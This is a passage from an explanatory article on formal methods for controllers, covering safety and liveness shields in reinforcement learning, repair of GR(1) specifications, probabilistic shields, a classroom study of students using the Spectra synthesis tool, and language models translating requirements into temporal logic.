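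Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids, with 100,000 steps on each. With a higher γ, the robot visited its required cells more often but collected less reward, especially when those cells were far from the reward. They compared the shielded robot with one that simply acted more randomly. The more random robot also visits every reachable cell infinitely often, with probability 1, but it reaches the required cells rarely and by accident. At a similar level of reward, the shielded robot visited them much more often. So on these grids the formal guarantee was little use by itself, and the useful result was control over how often the robot visited the required cells.

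They also applied the method to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not necessarily on the pad. The liveness shield directed the lander to the pad, which a shield that only prevented crashes wouldn't have done.

### Repairing a shield whose model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as its model assumes. If the tank's inlet delivers 3 litres per second, more than the model assumes, opening the valve at 93 litres can flood the room. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know which actions are dangerous.

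*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents a method for repairing the specification when this happens. The shield comes from a GR(1) game and blocks any step after which the environment could prevent the agent from reaching its goals. Liveness stays achievable, but the shield doesn't enforce it, so the learning agent still has to pursue the goals.

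Their first test is a pump in a mine:

G(highwater → X pump) ∧ G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump has to run after high water and stay off after methane, because running it could set off an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules. A monitor detects the violation, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If the specification is now unrealizable, the program uses the counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees as well. Here, the weakened guarantee requires pumping only when there is no methane. The program therefore gives up part of a goal, unlike the robot with the cup, which looked for new skills to meet its original goals.

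The agents trained while the assumption held, and Georgescu and colleagues then tested them in a mine where it could fail:

| Controller | Runs that satisfied the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized from the original specification, no learning | 0% | −821 |
| Synthesized from the repaired specification, no learning | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
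| Learning agent with a fixed shield for both rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the repaired shield | 100% | −765 |

The agent earned only slightly less reward with the repaired shield than with the static one, and it did much better than a synthesized controller that obeys the same rules but doesn't learn. Two learning methods that treat safety as a constraint during training satisfied the rules in only 1 percent of runs after the change.

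In the second test, a version of Seaquest, the oxygen runs out twice as fast once it falls to a certain level. The fixed shield failed in every run. The repaired shield succeeded in every run, with an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start. The two constrained methods were also safe every time, but they learned to be so cautious that their reward was only about 20.

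"Success" in both tests means satisfying the repaired guarantees, so the 100 percent partly reflects a lower standard. That is reasonable in the mine, since nothing could have satisfied the original guarantees. But logic alone doesn't determine which rule to weaken. A specification that keeps the pump running in high water even when there is methane would be just as realizable, and much more dangerous. An engineer should therefore review repairs of this kind, which are written as readable formulas. The search for a repair can also be slow for large specifications, and the agent has to pause until it finishes.

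One controller may also have to work with many machines. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) attaches a condition, called a prophecy, to each possible output instead of fixing the model in advance. In the paper's example, a scheduler assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one, so it may choose processor 1 in any system where that processor isn't busy. The prophecies are short branching-time formulas that a program learns from a few example systems. For a new system, a model checker tests which prophecies hold, and the program assembles a controller from the outputs they allow.

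If the new system signals "busy" only after an overload, the learned condition is misleading and the assembled controller is wrong. A final check of the whole controller detects the error, and the program learns a new condition that covers the new system. In the experiments, the learned conditions were much more compact than the exact ones from earlier work and still worked on new systems. The method handles only safety requirements, and it requires an accurate description of each new system.

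A shield can fail even with a correct formula if its inputs are wrong. If the tank's gauge can be off by up to 2 litres, the engineer can allow opening only when the gauge reads 91 or less, but there is no comparable margin for a driverless taxi that fails to recognize a pedestrian.

The same dependence affects *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a far more ambitious proposal that Anand and colleagues cite. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Seshia, propose basing the safety of advanced AI on a model of the world, a specification, and a proof that the AI satisfies the specification in that model. The shielded tank has all three on a tiny scale, and its model is two flow rates. An AI that writes software or advises people would need a model that includes how people respond and a specification of what must not happen to them. Both are much harder to write down.

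### Allowing a small risk

A shield can also fail in the opposite way, by blocking almost everything. Shields like the one for the tank rule out any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained without regard for safety fell into the pit with a probability of 12.5 percent. The classical shield reduced this to zero but let through only 2 percent of the agent's choices.

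An alternative is to accept a limited probability of failure. An older type of shield blocks only actions that raise the risk too much in one step. But small risks add up, and ten independent risks of 5 percent give about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure. In a test with a battery-powered device and a limit of 1 percent, one such shield blocked no actions, and the risk of failure was 48 percent.

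Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the risk within a limit and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot left or right, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit is a 50 percent chance of crashing. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one side is within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes. When a robot on the left heads for the shortcut, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the right. Blocking both shortcuts interferes with safe robots, and allowing both lets some robots exceed the limit. If the shield allows only the left shortcut, it interferes with a robot that takes only the right one, even though that robot is just as safe as one that takes only the left.

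Their online shield makes this choice from experience. It begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent attempted, as long as the total risk would stay within the limit even if the agent behaved as badly as the shield would then allow. Adding choices during an episode would break the guarantee.

On the grid with the pit, the online shield allowed 94 percent of choices with a limit of 20 percent, but the agent stayed within that limit even without a shield. A limit of 10 percent did require intervention, and the online shield then allowed 20 percent of choices, ten times as many as the classical shield. The online shield could check at least 700 choices per second on models with up to 87,000 states.

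These calculations require the probability of every outcome, which an engineer often doesn't know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes a shield that updates as the agent generates new data. A shield that blocks an untried action also prevents the agent from collecting data that could show the action is harmless, so there is a trade-off between safety and exploration.

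## Students writing specifications for robots and traffic lights

Researchers in the field wrote nearly all the specifications in the earlier cases, often for tools they had built themselves. For *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), Ma'ayan and Maoz instead followed 20 computer science students at Tel Aviv University through a semester-long workshop. The students could program, and more than half worked in industry, but they had no background in formal methods.

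The students worked in pairs with Spectra, a GR(1) language and synthesis tool that Maoz helped to develop. A Spectra specification declares which variables belong to the environment and which to the system, and labels every formula as an assumption or a guarantee. The keyword "alw" stands for G and "alwEv" for GF. Spectra also has counters, past operators and ready-made patterns, which it translates into GR(1) with extra variables.

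For the first four of 13 weeks, the students learned what these constructs mean. Ma'ayan and Maoz deliberately taught them nothing about how the synthesizer works. The pairs then had nine weeks for four tasks:

| Task | What the controller has to do | Median lines | Median assumptions | Median guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | Reach a target without hitting fixed obstacles | 47 | 0 | 6.5 |
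| Patrol (three variants) | Keep visiting three places | 64 to 110 | 5.5 to 8.5 | 9 to 18 |
| Vacuum cleaner | Collect rubbish, avoid forbidden areas and manage its energy | 181 | 6 | 29 |
| Junction | Control traffic lights for cars and pedestrians from four directions, in bad weather and with emergency vehicles | about 200 | 17 | 30 |

The students produced 88 specifications in 599 versions and exchanged 2,809 messages with their teachers. Twelve percent of the specifications they saved were unrealizable. The share of failed attempts was probably higher, because a pair could check a version before saving it.

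One pair of students thought synthesis suited the traffic junction best, because almost every guarantee there depended on inputs. They thought ordinary programming would have been much easier for the robots.

### Fog, then roadworks, then both

One pair described how they repaired their junction. Cars had to be able to drive eventually, but fog or roadworks could stop them.

| Attempt | Assumptions about fog and roadworks | How the environment wins |
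|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Fog forever |
| 2 | GF ¬fog | Roadworks forever, which block the cars from the south |
| 3 | GF ¬fog ∧ GF ¬roadworks | Fog and roadworks in turn, so that one of them always blocks the cars from the south |

Each time, Spectra showed the students an unrealizable core, which is a set of guarantees that no controller can satisfy together but that becomes realizable if any one of them is dropped. The students then worked out which assumption was missing.

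The third attempt fails because fog and roadworks can each be absent infinitely often without ever being absent at the same time. The assumption GF(¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks) rules this out. If cars need two consecutive clear steps to cross, this assumption is still too weak, because the environment could clear the road for only one step at a time.

The students could also have weakened the guarantee to GF(drive ∨ fog ∨ roadworks). That would be realizable too, but if fog kept returning, even occasionally, the controller would never have to let the cars go, just as the search robot did not have to visit room 3 when a target kept reappearing.

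### Explanations that take half an hour

Cores helped less as the specifications grew. One pair got a core of 14 guarantees from all over their specification. To find a core, the tool repeats the realizability check on many subsets of the guarantees, and the pair reported that each check took at least half an hour. They had to give up their routine of altering a guarantee, checking again and looking at the new core. Another pair got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states and changed their approach instead of trying to read it.

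Some pairs found simpler methods. They either added one guarantee at a time and checked after each to see which one caused a failure, or disabled whole paragraphs and restored them one by one.

Ma'ayan and Maoz don't report synthesis times for the individual specifications. Several pairs complained that they couldn't predict how long synthesis would take, and one pair found that it took too long after they replaced a pattern with a counter. Someone who knows the algorithm would expect this slowdown, because a counter from 0 to 15 can multiply the number of positions in the game by 16.

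### Realizable specifications with useless controllers

All the participants also found errors in specifications that were realizable. One pair ran their controller and saw that it met none of the guarantees. The specification was not well-separated, so the controller could satisfy it by making an assumption false, as the robot in the maze did.

Another pair made this mistake with a robot that returns to its starting place when its engine has a fault. They assumed that the fault is gone when the robot arrives:

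G(home → ¬fault)

But the environment sets "fault" before the robot moves, so it can't know that the robot is about to arrive. The robot can drive home during a fault and so break the assumption. The pair found the error by rereading the program that simulated the environment, and changed the assumption so that the fault ends one step later:

G(home → X ¬fault)

Some pairs wrote a requirement for the controller as an assumption about the environment. In one case, the robot kept visiting its targets during an engine fault because the pair had written the rule that it must return as an assumption. Another pair made the same kind of mistake in a "freeze" mode, and their specification still passed the checks for realizability and well-separation.

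A realizability check can reveal a missing assumption but not a missing guarantee, because removing a guarantee only makes the controller's task easier. The students therefore had to find missing guarantees by watching their controllers run.

Spectra has a "walker" that steps through a controller like a debugger. Several pairs of students used it for small specifications, but it became unwieldy with many variables. Everyone relied mainly on simulations they wrote in Java, usually with a random environment that had to obey the specification's assumptions. Random simulation missed rare cases. One pair described problems that appeared once in many runs, after they had decided everything worked. Other pairs made rare events more frequent or scripted particular situations.

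In *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration*, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) use a program to generate scenarios that cover combinations of values, such as every pair of values the controller can reach, instead of choosing scenarios at random. Students who used the program found errors they had missed before, including a car that drove in fog and another that crossed on red. In tests with planted errors, scenarios covering all pairs scored 1.7 times as high as random ones.

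### Patterns the students avoided

A specification pattern is a ready-made formula with blanks, meant to spare engineers the details of temporal logic. The students widely used simple abbreviations but used few patterns, and the median junction specification contained none. One pair tried patterns a few times, got an unrealizable specification every time, and found other solutions.

Students had trouble with what the patterns meant. One pair asked whether "P becomes true after Q" meant for one step or forever, and whether the current step counted. The phrase could stand for any of these formulas:

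- G(q → F p)
- G(q → XF p)
- G(q → FG p)

If p and q are both true at the first step and never again, the run satisfies only the first formula. Another pair of students gave up on a pattern and used the operator "once", which they understood immediately. The operator is true if something has held at the current step or any earlier one.

### What one class can show

The study is good evidence that capable programmers run into these problems, because Ma'ayan and Maoz could compare what the students wrote with the saved versions of their specifications. It is weaker evidence about how often other engineers would, because all the students attended one university and used one tool, and people who work on that tool taught the class. Ma'ayan and Maoz also left out two features they considered unready, a compact display of counterstrategies and automatic repairs, so the complaints about explanations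 don't apply to them.

The study had no comparison group that programmed the same controllers by hand, so it can't show whether synthesis saved time or prevented errors. Students can also forget to account for fog when they program traffic lights directly in Java.

### Three ways to miss the intention

Synthesis removes errors between the specification and the controller, but the specification can still differ from what the engineer wants. Suppose the rule for the junction is that no car drives in fog.

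| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is wrong | G(¬drive → fog), with the implication reversed | Cars must drive whenever the air is clear, even if pedestrians are crossing, and may also drive in fog |
| The specification is incomplete | The rule covers only cars from the north | Cars from the south may drive in fog |
| A proposition doesn't match the sensor | G(fog → ¬drive), with a sensor that misses thin fog | Cars drive in thin fog although the controller obeys the formula |

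A wrong formula rules out some behaviour that the engineer wants. An incomplete specification allows everything the engineer wants, but also behaviour the engineer doesn't want. A single example run can expose either problem if the engineer looks at the right one. A simulation can't expose the mismatched sensor, because it contains only the value of "fog" and not the weather, so someone has to test the sensor outdoors. The students never faced this problem, since their own programs set the inputs.

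The difficulty extends beyond this class. *Towards Reactive Synthesis as a Programming Paradigm* names the complexity of writing temporal logic specifications as a main obstacle to wider use. In September 2025, Chechik, Kang and colleagues, with Maoz among the organizers, held a seminar to plan research on "specification engineering" as an activity in its own right.

### Learning a specification from runs

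An engineer who can't write a formula may still be able to tell good behaviour from bad. The program in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (August 2026) starts with 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable runs, each six steps long and ending in a loop that repeats forever. It fixes the GR(1) form in advance and has a constraint solver fill in the conditions, trying short ones first. The resulting specification must hold for every acceptable run, while every unacceptable run must satisfy all the assumptions and violate at least one guarantee.

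The program took about ten minutes in total to find realizable specifications for all 60 benchmarks from Spectra's collection. A general LTL learner found formulas for 33. For a buffer with 20 senders, the general learner returned the unrealizable formula F x, where x is an input representing a request from one of the senders. The new program avoids this mistake by allowing only inputs in recurring assumptions and only outputs in recurring guarantees. This restriction also excludes useful guarantees such as the search robot's GF(r1 ∨ s), which contains both an input and an output.

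The tests checked only whether a formula separated the 40 runs and was realizable, so these results don't show that the program recovered the intended rules. With ten variables, there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible six-step runs, so very different formulas can agree on 40 of them. A generator produced the runs, half of them directly from the original specifications. An engineer with recordings from a real machine would have to label them and hope that they included the important mistakes.

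### Translating requirements from English

Language models can write a formula from an English sentence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83 percent correct on the first attempt, and GPT-5 mini did worst, with 63 percent. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so current results are probably better.

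Length and apparent difficulty were poor guides to which requirements would cause trouble. One of the harder-looking ones, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, was correct every time. The lowest score, 17 percent, was for a short rule that allows a manual override except during two special conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic mode is active and p that an override is permitted. If e is true, the left side is false, so the formula permits an override exactly when it should be forbidden. Newcomb and Ochoa put this down to an implication in the wrong direction. To forbid the override, the formula has to start from p and require that neither condition holds.

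Under another rule, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. The models often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and only 27 percent of the formulas were correct. Across all the requirements, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 omissions and 29 badly formed propositions. Some propositions combined several events, which would make them hard to connect to a sensor.

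Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, added automatic checks to a smaller, older language model. Their system uses a list of what each proposition means to write the requirement in a restricted English with phrases such as "always" and "eventually", and a parser converts this to LTL. Spot then rejects any formula that every run or no run satisfies. Training rewarded the model for formulas that passed this check.

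In the end, 86 percent of the formulas passed the test, but only 28 percent were equivalent to the reference formula, so at most a third of those that passed had the expected meaning. The test can't distinguish G(p → F q) from G(q → F p), because some runs satisfy each formula and others violate it. Equivalence to the reference formula may be too strict a standard for ambiguous sentences, however.

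Spot tests whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a run that satisfies exactly one of them. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing. As in the plain-English experiment on the competition's benchmarks, this works only if there is already a correct formula to compare against.

### Asking people about runs

Newcomb and Ochoa found a model's explanations of its formulas helpful for checking them. But an explanation can repeat the misunderstanding that produced the formula, so they also recommend using a tool that draws the formula as a timeline.

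Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) present a tool called PICK in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK starts with several candidate formulas and shows the user runs that satisfy some of them but not others. The user accepts or rejects each run without having to read a formula. PICK normally discards a candidate once two of the answers contradict it.

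For example, suppose a red light should be on at exactly one step. Two of the candidates were

F(r ∧ X G ¬r)

(¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

The first formula only requires that there be a last step at which the red light is on. A run in which the light is on, off, on and then off forever satisfies it, even though the light was on twice. The second formula is correct and rejects that run. A user who also rejects the run gives evidence against the first formula.

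Prasad and colleagues tried this on three such problems with 50 people recruited online, who didn't need to know LTL. They ended with the correct formula in 56 percent of cases and were wrong in the rest. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written correct formulas for the same problems 43 and 44 percent of the time. But the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the right one. If no candidate fits, the user can reject them all, and then at least knows that something is wrong with the candidates or the request.

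The traffic-light specifications in this test included no assumptions about the environment. If a specification for a junction did include them, PICK might show a run in which the environment breaks an assumption and all the lights then turn green. This run satisfies the usual formula, in which the assumptions imply the guarantees, but most people would reject it and so would vote against a correct formula. PICK would probably have to ask about assumptions and guarantees separately.
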